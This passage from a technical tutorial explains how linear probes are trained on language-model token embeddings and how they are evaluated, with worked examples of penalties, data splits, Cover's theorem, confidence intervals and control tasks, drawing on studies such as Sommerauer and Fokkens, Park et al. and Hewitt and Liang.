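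If only the probe did well, that would suggest the vectors carry the property itself. If both did well, the result would be inconclusive, and if both did badly, the property was probably missing from the vectors. They predicted beforehand that vectors would capture properties that affect how things interact with the world, such as being dangerous, but not colours or materials.

The table shows F1 scores. The "always yes" column, calculated here from the class sizes, gives the F1 of a classifier that labels every word positive.

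| Property | Positive / negative words | Always yes | Similarity | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in cooking | 142 / 61 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| Dangerous | 177 / 104 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Kills | 101 / 69 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Found in seas | 83 / 72 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Has wheels | 79 / 349 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Made of wood | 87 / 282 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Black | 42 / 89 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
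| Red | 29 / 80 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Yellow | 24 / 68 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.47 |

Most of these results fit the predictions. The probe did well on "dangerous" and "used in cooking", where similarity did badly, and both methods did badly on red and yellow. Some individual results are also impressive, such as the neural network classing the rhinoceros as dangerous and the giraffe and zebra as not dangerous.

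Contrary to the predictions, "made of wood" and "black" had high probe scores and very low similarity scores. Sommerauer and Fokkens attribute this to their negatives. Many of the negatives for "made of wood" were animals and foods, and many of the positives for "black" were animals, so a probe could do well by recognising those categories. This is the same problem as with cities and random tokens. For three properties, they had enough crowd judgments to build a set without the bias. On "dangerous", the probe's score fell only from 0.88 to 0.86, while the similarity score rose from 0.58 to 0.61.

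The similarity method was a weak baseline, though. It used no negative examples, and a single average was bound to fail on a property shared by weapons, animals and drugs. For "dangerous" and "kills", it scored lower than labelling every token positive. The probe's higher score shows that it used more than closeness to one central point, but it could still have been detecting several separate categories, such as guns, big cats and narcotics, rather than danger in general.

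In her doctoral thesis, *Diagnosing Semantic Properties in Distributional Representations of Word Meaning*, Sommerauer (2022) tested this with 21 properties, more varied positives, closer negatives and a much stronger comparison. She picked a random word from a property's dataset, added its nearest neighbour, then that word's nearest neighbour, and so on until the chain had as many words as the property's positive class. The chain then served as a meaningless "positive" class whose words were linked only by similarity. Probes reached an average F1 of about 0.76 on these chains with vectors trained on Wikipedia, compared with 0.57 with random vectors.

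Only seven properties beat their chains in all three tables of vectors she tried: flying, laying eggs, and being juicy, square, winged, wheeled or used in cooking. Nine fell short in all three, including black, blue, green and red. "Dangerous" beat its chains only in the Wikipedia vectors and fell short in the Google News vectors, where the 2018 study had found it.

She also looked at the test words whose nearest training word had the opposite label. In the Wikipedia vectors, the probe for flying got 5 of these 12 words right, compared with 33 of the other 36. It wrongly classified "duck" as unable to fly, apparently because the nearest training word was "rabbit". Copying the nearest word's label would get none of the 12 right, so the probe had some further information, but not much.

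Small datasets don't explain these failures. Sommerauer ran the same tests on words for women, such as "actress" and "nun", with datasets cut down to the same sizes, and the probes usually got the hard cases right. She concluded that the probes had probably learned fine-grained categories rather than separate properties. Her analysis of the training text supports this, since the names of birds tend to occur near each other, and this affected the vectors more than direct mentions of flying did. Quigley's results with the property norms agree, with a median held-out error in GloVe of 0.65 for categories and 0.87 for other properties. Colour and size had the highest errors.

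This helps a city probe, since "city" is a category. A probe for "capital city" would be closer to the difficult cases, and its negatives should be large cities that are not capitals.

### Splitting by word family and by subgroup

Inflected and derived forms in the training set can leak a test token's label, just as " Boston" can leak the label of "Boston". If " dogs" is in the training set, " dog" is hardly an unseen example of an animal, and training on " Parisian" gives the probe some information about " Paris".

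The remedy is again to keep related tokens on the same side of the split, this time by grouping all the tokens built on the same word into a word family. The researcher converts each token to lower case, removes the leading space and reduces the word to its dictionary form, so that " Dogs" and "dog" both become "dog". Derived forms such as "Parisian", and translations such as "Wien" for Vienna, need a list or a check by hand. If 300 tokens form 120 families, 96 families can go into training and 24 into the test set. When it isn't clear whether two tokens belong together, merging them is safer, because it makes the split only slightly less flexible.

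Each family of tokens needs to stay in the same split even when its members have different labels. If " Paris" is a positive in the training set and " Parisian" is a negative in the test set, their similarity will push the probe towards the wrong answer, and the score will be too low instead of too high.

Testing one word at a time, as Sommerauer and Fokkens did, leaves all the words related to the test word in the training set. Some of these were nearly identical to the test word. Their "kills" data included both "dengue" and "dengue virus", and their "dangerous" data included both "imitation pistol" and "imitation handgun". They also reported that the probe correctly classified meth, cocaine and oxycodone as dangerous, although all three lie far from the average dangerous thing. However, when the probe classified cocaine, its training set included meth and oxycodone.

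A stricter test holds out a whole subgroup. If 60 of the 300 cities are in Asia, the researcher can train on the other 240 and test on those 60. The training set has as many cities as the ordinary split, so a lack of examples can't explain a lower score. If the share of cities the probe identifies drops from 85% to 60%, part of what it learned was specific to the regions it trained on, such as the way American newspapers write about American cities.

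The negatives have to follow the same split. If " Toyota" and " Samsung" stay in training while " Tokyo" and " Seoul" are held out, every Asian name in the training set is a negative, and the probe may learn that Asian names are not cities. Asian people, companies and rivers therefore belong in the test set too. Frequency needs another check because the Asian cities with their own tokens may be rarer in English text than the European ones, and that alone could cause a drop in test performance.

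Repeating the test with each continent held out in turn gives several scores, and the lowest is often more informative than the average. Which subgroups to hold out depends on the claim. Holding out continents tests whether the direction works across regions, but every group still contains mostly large, famous cities. Testing whether it works for small cities would require holding those out instead, as far as the vocabulary has tokens for them. Sommerauer and Fokkens planned a test of this kind for the properties they studied, with no semantic category appearing in both training and testing. For "dangerous", that would mean training on weapons and animals and testing on drugs and diseases.

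## Training the linear classifier

After choosing, labelling and splitting the tokens, a researcher can use any of several standard methods to find the weights w and the bias b. On the same tokens, these methods often reach similar accuracy but give different directions, which matters when treating the probe direction as the concept's own direction.

### A probe worked out by hand

The simplest method, the difference of means, subtracts the average negative vector from the average positive vector to get w, and places the boundary halfway between the two averages. For example, if the positives are (2, 1) and (3, 2) and the negatives are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the averages are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 0.5), so w is (2, 1) and the boundary passes through (1.5, 1).

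1. The positives average (2.5, 1.5) and the negatives average (0.5, 0.5).
2. The difference is w = (2, 1).
3. The midpoint of the two averages is (1.5, 1), and its score w·x is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1 = 4. The threshold is therefore 4, which is the same as a bias of −4.

| Point | Label | w·x | w·x − 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | positive | 5 | 1 |
| (3, 2) | positive | 8 | 4 |
| (0, 1) | negative | 1 | −3 |
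| (1, 0) | negative | 2 | −2 |
| (1, 3) | new | 5 | 1 |

The probe gets all four training points right and classifies the new point as positive.

But other directions separate the same points. With w = (1, 1) and a threshold of 2, the positives score 3 and 5 and the negatives both score 1. This probe also classifies (1, 3) as positive. Both probes give (0, 3) a score of 3, which is below the first threshold but above the second, so they classify it differently. The four training points aren't enough to determine which probe is right.

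### Logistic regression and its penalty

Logistic regression is the usual choice for a linear probe. It turns the score z = w·x + b into a probability,

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

which is 0.5 on the boundary and approaches 1 or 0 far from it. Training then looks for the w and b that minimise

L = −(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

where N is the number of training tokens and y is 1 for a positive token and 0 for a negative one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used this loss to train a probe on hidden states.

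For a positive token, only the term −log p remains. It is 0.11 if the probe gives the token a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1. For a negative token, the term is −log(1 − p), so in both cases the loss is largest for confident mistakes. In each step of gradient descent, a token changes w by a multiple of (y − p)x, so a city with p = 0.1 moves w strongly towards its own vector, while one with p = 0.99 has almost no effect.

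The last part, α‖w‖², is the L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights multiplied by a constant α that the researcher chooses. Without it, the loss has no minimum when the classes are linearly separable. In the example above, w = (2, 1) and b = −4 give an average loss of 0.127. Doubling w and b lowers the loss to 0.037, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to about 0.00001, although no classification changes. Training could continue forever, and in practice it ends when the software reaches its stopping rule. With α = 0.01, the total loss is 0.291 when w and b are halved, 0.177 at their original values and 0.237 when they are doubled, so the weights settle at a finite size.

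When dimensions outnumber examples, a worse problem is that the training data can't determine the weights. The city probe has 4,096 weights and a bias, but only 480 training tokens. Fitting a chosen score to every token means solving 480 equations with 4,097 unknowns, which is possible for any labels as long as the vectors are linearly independent. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence about the concept. There are also at least 3,617 independent ways to change the weights and bias without changing any training score, and these changes do affect the scores of unseen tokens.

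The penalty makes the solution for w unique. Any part of w perpendicular to all the training vectors would make w longer without improving any training score, so the solution has no such part and is a weighted sum of the training vectors. The penalty also limits how much the probe can rely on accidental patterns among the 480 tokens, because exploiting a faint pattern requires large weights.

The right α depends on the scale of the vectors. If one model's token vectors are a tenth as long as another's, its probe needs weights ten times as large to produce the same scores, and the penalty becomes a hundred times as large. The same default setting can therefore have little effect on one model's probe and a large effect on another's. The Python library scikit-learn sets the penalty through its inverse, C. In the notation above, α = 1/(2CN), so the default C = 1 means α ≈ 0.001 for 480 tokens.

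An L1 penalty uses the sum of the absolute weights instead, which makes many weights exactly zero. The model may also store the concept in coordinates whose weights are zero. Wang, Qiu and colleagues found that about ten coordinates, chosen this way from all layers together, were enough for their grammaticality probe to work well. But probes on randomly chosen coordinates also did better than expected, so the information was spread widely, and the selected coordinates just held more of it than average.

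### Other ways to find the weights

In this table, μ₊ and μ₋ are the class averages, S is the within-class covariance matrix, and t is +1 for a positive token and −1 for a negative one.

| Method | Weights | Does better when |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | w = μ₊ − μ₋ | there are few tokens |
| Linear discriminant analysis | w = S⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋) | coordinates are correlated and there is enough data to estimate S |
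| Support vector machine | minimise the average of max(0, 1 − t(w·x + b)), plus α‖w‖² | the classes barely overlap and the labels near the boundary are reliable |
| Ridge regression | minimise the average of (w·x + b − y)², plus α‖w‖² | the researcher is probing many concepts on the same tokens |
| Logistic regression | minimise L above | the researcher wants probabilities, or has no reason to prefer another method |

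Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for how coordinates vary within each class. If a coordinate varies a lot among cities and among non-cities, a gap between the averages on that coordinate is weak evidence, and S⁻¹ reduces its weight. In the four-point example, the within-class variation is the same in every direction, so LDA also gives (2, 1).

S is hard to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 480 tokens has no inverse. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a matrix that has equal variance in every direction. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates the proportions from the data. At full shrinkage, LDA becomes the difference of means. With enough words, LDA can work very well on fixed word vectors. *An Exploratory Analysis on the Explanatory Potential of Embedding-Based Measures*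 (2025) used it to predict which prefix a Malay word contains, testing each word on a model trained on the others. LDA was right for 93% of words, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common prefix.

A support vector machine (SVM) finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side. In the four-point example, it gives the second probe, w = (1, 1) with a threshold of 2. The points (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0) fix that boundary, and moving (3, 2) further out would not change it. This helps if typical cities are easy to classify and only the borderline ones matter, but the boundary then depends on a few labels. *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings* (2019) found that simple linear SVMs did surprisingly well on word vectors compared with a method designed to find interpretable directions.

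Ridge regression treats the labels 0 and 1 as numbers to predict. Its solution is w = (XᵀX + NαI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the centred training vectors, one per row, y holds the centred labels and I is the identity matrix. The matrix to invert doesn't depend on the labels, so a researcher can do the slow inversion once and reuse the result for hundreds of concepts.

The drawback of ridge regression is that it penalises scores for being too high as well as too low. Quigley gives the example of four points on a line at 1, 2, 3 and 4, with labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The best-fitting straight line predicts −0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1, so a cut-off of 0.5 classifies every point correctly. If the last point moves from 4 to 20, further onto the correct side, the prediction for the point at 3 falls to 0.36 and that point is misclassified. Logistic regression and SVMs don't have this problem, because a point far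 on the correct side adds almost nothing to their loss.

As the penalty grows, the directions from ridge and logistic regression both approach μ₊ − μ₋. The SVM's direction does too when the classes are equal in size. With few tokens and many dimensions, the strength of the penalty can matter more than the choice of method.

### Choosing the penalty

A penalty that is too weak lets the probe fit chance patterns in the training tokens, while one that is too strong removes useful information, especially in directions along which the vectors vary little. In ridge regression, a penalty of strength α multiplies the unpenalised weight along each principal direction of the training vectors by v/(v + α), where v is the variance in that direction. With α = 0.1, a direction with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight, while one with variance 0.01 keeps 9%.

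The researcher has to find a good value by trial, without looking at the 120 test tokens:

1. Divide the 480 training tokens into five folds of 96, keeping each word family in one fold.
2. For each value of α on a wide grid, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, train on four folds and test on the fifth. Repeat until each fold has served as the test.
3. Pick the α with the best average result and retrain on all 480 tokens.
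4. Score the 120 test tokens once.

Any scaling should also be done inside this loop. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) calculated the means and standard deviations from each training portion alone, so the test tokens could not influence them.

Using the same tokens to choose the penalty and to report the result inflates the result, though sometimes only slightly. Quigley chose each concept's penalty from six values using the same held-out error that the paper reports. Choosing it on inner folds instead changed the median errors by at most 0.01. The effect can be larger for other settings. One method that Hazenoot and colleagues tested needs a cut-off for its scores. Choosing the cut-off on the 500 test sentences rather than on separate validation sentences raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points on average and 3.8 at most, and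 F1 by 2.1 points on average and 25.2 at most.

### Unequal classes and the bias

If the researcher trains on the whole vocabulary instead of 300 cities and 300 other tokens, the 49,700 negatives dominate the average loss. The probe can then reach a low loss while missing most of the cities. Class weights counteract this by multiplying each token's loss by

N/(K·N_c)

where K is the number of classes and N_c the number of training tokens in the token's class. Each city gets a weight of 50,000/(2 × 300) = 83.3 and each other token 0.503, so the two classes have equal influence.

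Giving a rare class more weight can't make up for having too few examples of it. In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled words from *Pride and Prejudice* and trained a probe on their hidden states in BERT. Only 17 of the 3,561 training examples expressed causality, so each had a weight of 41.89, compared with 0.28 for the largest class. The probe found six of the eight causality words in the test set (75%), but only half of the words it labelled as causal were correct. The whole dataset had just 25 causality examples, which were repetitions of seven words, such as "for" and "therefore".

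Class imbalance affects the bias most directly. Without class weights, the bias b that logistic regression learns reflects how rare the concept is. If the vectors in both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, the imbalance adds the logarithm of the class ratio, log(300/49,700) = −5.11, to b and leaves the ideal w unchanged. A researcher can therefore train on equal classes and subtract 5.11 from the bias before applying the probe to the whole vocabulary. The city probe wrongly accepted 9 of the 60 non-cities in its test. At that rate, without this correction, it would accept about 7,455 of the 49,700 non-city tokens in the vocabulary, and only 3.5% of the tokens it accepted would be cities.

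The penalty should normally exclude the bias, because penalising it pulls the boundary towards the origin. Scikit-learn's logistic regression excludes the bias by default, but its linear SVM class, LinearSVC, does not. Centring the vectors first makes penalising the bias matter much less.

Rare concepts also make ridge errors hard to interpret. For Quigley's WordNet categories, which were all rare among the nouns tested, ridge regression had a median held-out error of 0.93 in GloVe, barely better than always predicting the average. Logistic probes with balanced class weights had a median AUC of 0.95 on the same nouns. The probes ranked members above non-members very well, even though no linear function came close to giving 1 for every member and 0 for every other noun.

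### From probe weights to a concept direction

A probe's direction depends on which tokens are in the training set. To measure how much, a researcher can randomly split the training tokens in half, train a probe on each half, and calculate the cosine similarity between the two directions. Comparing probes trained on two random 80% samples is a weaker test because the samples share about four fifths of their tokens.

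Unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions have a cosine similarity of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√4,096, or 0.016. A similarity of 0.5 is far above chance, but directions this similar can still contain a lot of noise. Two directions have a similarity of about 0.5 if each is the sum of a shared part and an independent error of the same size. Each is then about 45 degrees from the shared part, a similarity of √0.5, or 0.71. Accuracy can stay steady across splits while the classifier's direction changes this much, because much of the change can be along directions in which the tokens hardly differ.

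Even a perfectly stable probe direction can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the vectors. For example, city tokens might average 1 higher than other tokens on one coordinate and the same on a second. Within each class, both coordinates might have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 because they also vary with an unrelated property, such as how formal the surrounding text tends to be.

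The concept's own direction here is (1, 0), and the difference of means finds it. If the values are normally distributed, that probe is 69% accurate. LDA gives weights proportional to (1, −0.9) and is 87% accurate. The second coordinate contains no information about cities by itself, but it can be used to estimate how much of the first coordinate is due to the unrelated property, so subtracting it removes most of the noise. Logistic regression with a weak penalty and plenty of data would find nearly the same weights.

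The better classifier therefore points 42 degrees away from the concept's direction. A coordinate can have a large weight without carrying the concept, and adding w to a token's vector would change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to cities. LDA or logistic regression is usually better for classifying tokens, but the difference of means is safer for describing how vectors with the concept differ from those without it, provided the classes match on everything else. Multiplying the LDA weights by S also recovers the difference of means.

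### Category vectors in Gemma's output matrix

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) estimated directions for hundreds of categories in Gemma-2B, an open model from Google. They used the output matrix U, which is also the token embedding matrix because the model ties the two.

A concept vector is defined by its effect when added to the model's final hidden state. Adding the vector for "animal" should make animal words more likely without changing the odds between "dog" and "cat". A perfect vector of this kind provably has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of 0 with every other word. A good estimate should therefore have high dot products with animal words, and these should vary as little as possible.

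The method is a variant of linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It first whitens the token vectors, centring and transforming them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have variance 1. For each category, it takes the mean m and covariance matrix C of the training words, calculates C⁻¹m, and scales the result so that its length equals the average projection of the training words onto it. There is no explicit negative class, but whitening moves the average of the whole vocabulary to 0, so m is already the difference between the category mean and the vocabulary average. Estimating C required Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage because a category could have as few as 50 words in a space of 2,048 dimensions.

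The 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories came from WordNet. Park and colleagues estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%, using a scale set so that the training words average 1. For most noun categories, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the held-out words also scored close to 0, so the result depends on which vector belongs to which word. They report similar findings for Llama 3 8B.

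This is good evidence that category membership is decodable, but the test was fairly easy. The negatives were random words, which are easy to tell apart from category members. The word lists also included plurals and capitalised forms, so " dog" could be in the training set and " Dogs" in the test set. The method covers only words that have their own token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) addressed this limit by studying names such as "Babe Ruth" in hidden states.

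Park and colleagues also calculated how adding a vector would change the model's output scores. Moving from "plant" to "animal" raised the scores of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average, but changed the scores of reptile words relative to mammal words by only −0.06. The change still varied between individual reptile and mammal pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.22. These changes follow from dot products with the rows of U and are the same for every text, so they are not evidence of how the earlier layers use the concept.

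The most disputed claim is Park and colleagues' finding that the vector for a category such as "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the step from it to a subcategory such as "mammal". In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces this pattern almost automatically. They found the same pattern for categories made of random objects, and even in an untrained output matrix.

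For example, let a, b and c be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and let their average m = (a + b + c)/3 represent a category containing all three. Then m·(a − m) = 1/3 − 1/3 = 0 whatever the tokens mean, because a is one of the vectors in the average. Park and colleagues tested for this by drawing a separate 70% sample of words for each category, so that a subcategory's sample was no longer contained in its parent's. With separate samples, the real vectors stayed close to perpendicular but the shuffled ones did not.

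In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) offer an explanation that fits both sets of results fairly well. They assumed only that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other more often, and showed that vectors built from such statistics have the same nearly perpendicular steps. Their theory also predicts that the main directions of variation separate broad groups first, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. Word2vec and Gemma-2B matched this prediction much better than shuffled vectors, and in Gemma the result held with and without whitening. The hierarchy in the vectors is therefore real, but it doesn't require a special mechanism for representing categories.

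## Reading the validation accuracy

A trained probe has one accuracy on the 480 training tokens and another on the 120 held-out tokens. Training accuracy means very little, because a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit almost any labels. Held-out accuracy is evidence, but how much a score like 95% means depends on the number of tokens in the test, how rare the concept is, and the accuracy the same procedure reaches when there is no concept to find.

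### Why training accuracy means so little

Counting equations already showed that a probe with 4,097 adjustable numbers can fit any labels on 480 tokens. In 1965 Thomas Cover proved a more general result, which also applies when the tokens outnumber the dimensions. There are 2^N ways to label N points as positive or negative, and Cover's theorem gives the number of these labellings that a flat boundary can separate. For a probe with a bias in d dimensions, the number is

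2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

where (N−1 choose k) is the number of ways to pick k items from N−1. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) uses this form. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the version for a boundary that must pass through the origin, where the sum stops at d−1.

For example, four points in a plane have 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings give diagonally opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different labels.

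The proof adds one point at a time, as *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) explains. If a boundary for a separable labelling of the existing points can pass through the new point, shifting the boundary slightly one way or the other gives the new point either label, so that labelling becomes two. Otherwise, the new point's label is fixed and the labelling stays one. Requiring the boundary to pass through a given point uses one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is the count for the same number of points in one dimension fewer. The new total is the old count plus this number. Adding a fifth point in the plane gives 14 + 8 = 22 labellings.

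In the city example, N−1 is 479 and the sum runs up to k = 4,096. Terms above k = 479 are zero, because you can't choose more than 479 items from 479, so the sum is 2^479. Doubling it gives 2^480, the number of possible labellings of the 480 training tokens. A flat boundary would therefore separate the two classes perfectly even if the researcher had labelled the tokens by flipping a coin.

Dividing the count by 2^N gives the share of labellings that are separable, which equals the chance of getting at most d heads in N−1 coin flips. In 4,096 dimensions, the share is 98.5% for 8,000 tokens, exactly half for 8,194 and 1.2% for 8,400. A perfect fit is therefore surprising only when there are more than twice as many training tokens as dimensions.

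The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on one line in a plane. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) describes this as a weak condition, because random points drawn from a smooth distribution meet it with probability 1. However, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that the condition usually fails when data concentrates on low-dimensional structures, and they prove that fewer labellings are then separable. The four training points in the previous section's worked example illustrate this. Three of them, (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2), lie on a line, so no linear boundary can give the middle one a different label from both its neighbours, which leaves 12 separable labellings instead of 14.

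Structure of this kind rarely makes training accuracy informative for a token embedding matrix. If the 480 vectors all lay in a flat subspace of 100 dimensions, the formula would apply with d = 100, and almost no random labelling would be separable. The researcher can check for this by appending a 1 to each training vector and computing the rank of the resulting matrix. If the rank is 480, every labelling is separable, whatever other structure the vectors have.

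### How much 120 tokens can tell

Suppose the researcher improves the city probe until it classifies 114 of the 120 held-out tokens correctly, 57 from each class. The accuracy is 95%, but another 120 tokens would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. With n test tokens and an observed accuracy p, it runs between the two values of

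[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For p = 0.95 and n = 120, it runs from 89.5% to 97.7%, or about 90% to 98%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1−p)/n), works badly near 100%. For a probe with no mistakes in 120 tokens it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval still extends down to 96.9%.

Random guessing on 120 tokens gives 50% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, so about 95% of the time its accuracy would fall between 41% and 59%. The city probe's accuracy is far outside that range. An accuracy of 57% would be inside it. On 1,200 tokens, however, 57% would be clear evidence that a probe does better than guessing, because the range for guessing would be 47% to 53%.

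The range also applies only to a single test. A researcher who tests 200 concepts, none of which the vectors encode, should expect about five to score above 59% by chance, so reporting only those five would be misleading.

Both calculations treat the 120 tokens as independent, but tokens from the same word family are not. In the extreme case, the 120 tokens are 60 words, each with and without a leading space, and the probe always classifies both forms the same way. The test then has only 60 independent results, and the interval widens to 86–98%. Counting word families instead of tokens is more cautious.

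Overlapping intervals are a poor guide for comparing two probes on the same tokens, because only the tokens on which the probes disagree matter. Suppose a second probe gets 109 of the 120 tokens right. It misses seven tokens that the city probe gets right, and the city probe misses two that it gets right. Nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 18% of the time, so the city probe's five-token lead might easily be luck.

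None of these figures accounts for variation from the choice of training tokens. A different 480 would have produced a different probe, so it helps to repeat the whole procedure with, say, 20 random splits and report the spread of the scores. But the 20 runs share most of their tokens, so averaging their scores reduces the uncertainty less than averaging 20 separate experiments would.

### From a balanced test to the whole vocabulary

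Half the tokens in the test are cities, but in the invented vocabulary only 300 out of 50,000 are. If the improved probe keeps its recall of 95% and its false-alarm rate of 5% on the whole vocabulary, the results are:

| | Classified as city | Classified as other |
|---|---|---|
| 300 cities | 285 | 15 |
| 49,700 other tokens | 2,485 | 47,215 |

Accuracy is still 95%, but precision has fallen from 95% to 285/2,770, or about 10%, so about nine in ten of the tokens the probe accepts are not cities. This is consistent with the good test result. Cities make up only 0.6% of the vocabulary, so they are 17 times as common among the accepted tokens as in the vocabulary as a whole. The vectors carry information about the concept, but the probe is too imprecise to be useful for compiling a list of cities.

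The precision estimate of 10% is very rough because it rests on three false alarms among 60 tokens. The Wilson interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.7% to 13.7%, which corresponds to about 850 to 6,800 false alarms on the whole vocabulary and a precision from 25% down to 4%. The false-alarm rate may also be lower on the vocabulary than in the test if the test used matched negatives, which resemble cities more than most tokens do.

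Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall somewhat. To reach a precision of 50% while finding 285 cities, the probe would need a false-alarm rate of 0.57%. Sixty negatives are too few to confirm a rate that low, since a probe with no false alarms among them could still have a true rate of almost 5%. Confirming it would take about 520 negatives with no false alarms.

A more direct check is to score every token in the vocabulary, sort the tokens by score, and read the top 100. If 70 of them are cities, precision at that cut-off is 70%, regardless of the accuracy on the balanced test. Reading the list can also reveal cities that were missing from the original labels and the kinds of non-city tokens that the probe scores highly. The researcher should exclude the training tokens from this count, since the probe was trained on their labels.

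### Control tasks

An accuracy far above 50% rules out guessing, but it doesn't show whether the result is due to the vectors or to the probe. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, raised this question for hidden states. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. They drew the random tags with the same frequencies as the real ones, so that guessing would be no easier on one task than on the other.

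The random tags have nothing to do with language, so a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity. They compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small neural networks.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
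| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, with 97.3% for the large MLP and 97.2% for the linear probe. But the control task shows that the MLP could have reached much of its score by memorising words, so its score is weaker evidence about ELMo. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, and that the probe was using that information.

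In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) rejected the distinction behind the control task. They argued that probing estimates mutual information, which is how much a vector reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe gives a lower limit on that quantity, and a more accurate probe gives a closer one, so they recommended using the most accurate probe researchers can train. They saw no sense in penalising a probe for memorising, and added that memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

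They also found the control task itself artificial. Each word always has the same random tag, whereas a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. The best possible solution is a lookup table that repeats the tag of any word in the training set and guesses the commonest tag for the rest. Its accuracy is

1 − (share of test words that are new) × (share of those without the commonest tag)

With 5% new words, 85% of which have some other tag, that comes to 95.75%.

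This is a good argument against choosing probes by selectivity alone, but it creates a problem for probing in general. Pimentel and colleagues prove that if every hidden state is unique, a model's hidden states contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. Measuring that information perfectly would therefore reveal nothing about the model. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave open how to define ease of extraction. Description length, which a later section covers, is one attempt. Hewitt and Liang's control was a rough measure of ease of extraction.

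*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) showed a further weakness by running a control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. A linear probe's accuracy on the random tags fell from 48.75% with GPT-2 to 35.76% with the copy, and an MLP's fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe and how easily it can distinguish words by their vectors.

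### Why random labels say little about token vectors

Memorisation is hardly a concern when probing a token embedding matrix. Hewitt and Liang's probes could memorise labels because words such as "dog" appeared in both training and test sentences. In the embedding matrix E, each token has only one vector, so a token in the training set can't also be in the test set. A lookup table of training labels therefore has no entry for any test token, and its accuracy on random city labels is 50%, the same as guessing.

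In a control task where a coin flip decides each token's label, the training labels contain no information about the test labels, so neither a linear probe nor an MLP can beat guessing on average. The researcher can therefore predict the control's score without training anything. Reporting that the real probe beat the control by 45 points adds nothing to comparing its accuracy with guessing.

The control is still useful for catching leaks. Suppose every token in the dataset has a twin that differs only by a leading space, and the researcher gives both twins the same random label. If the split doesn't keep twins together, about 80% of the test tokens have a twin in the training set, as calculated earlier for the city names. A probe that copies the twin's label would be right on those tokens and on half of the rest, or about 90% overall. An accuracy anywhere near that on random labels means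 the split leaks, and the accuracy on the real labels is probably inflated too.

### Controls that still work

A useful control keeps something about the real experiment that might explain the score, and removes the concept. These four differ in how much they keep:

| Control | What it keeps | Expected held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | Labels and dimensions | About 50% |
| Shuffled rows | Labels and the actual set of vectors | About 50% |
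| Labels shuffled within surface groups | Vectors, class sizes and surface differences | 50% to above 90%, depending on the negatives |
| False concepts made of similar words | Vectors, class sizes and similarity between positives | Often well above 50% |

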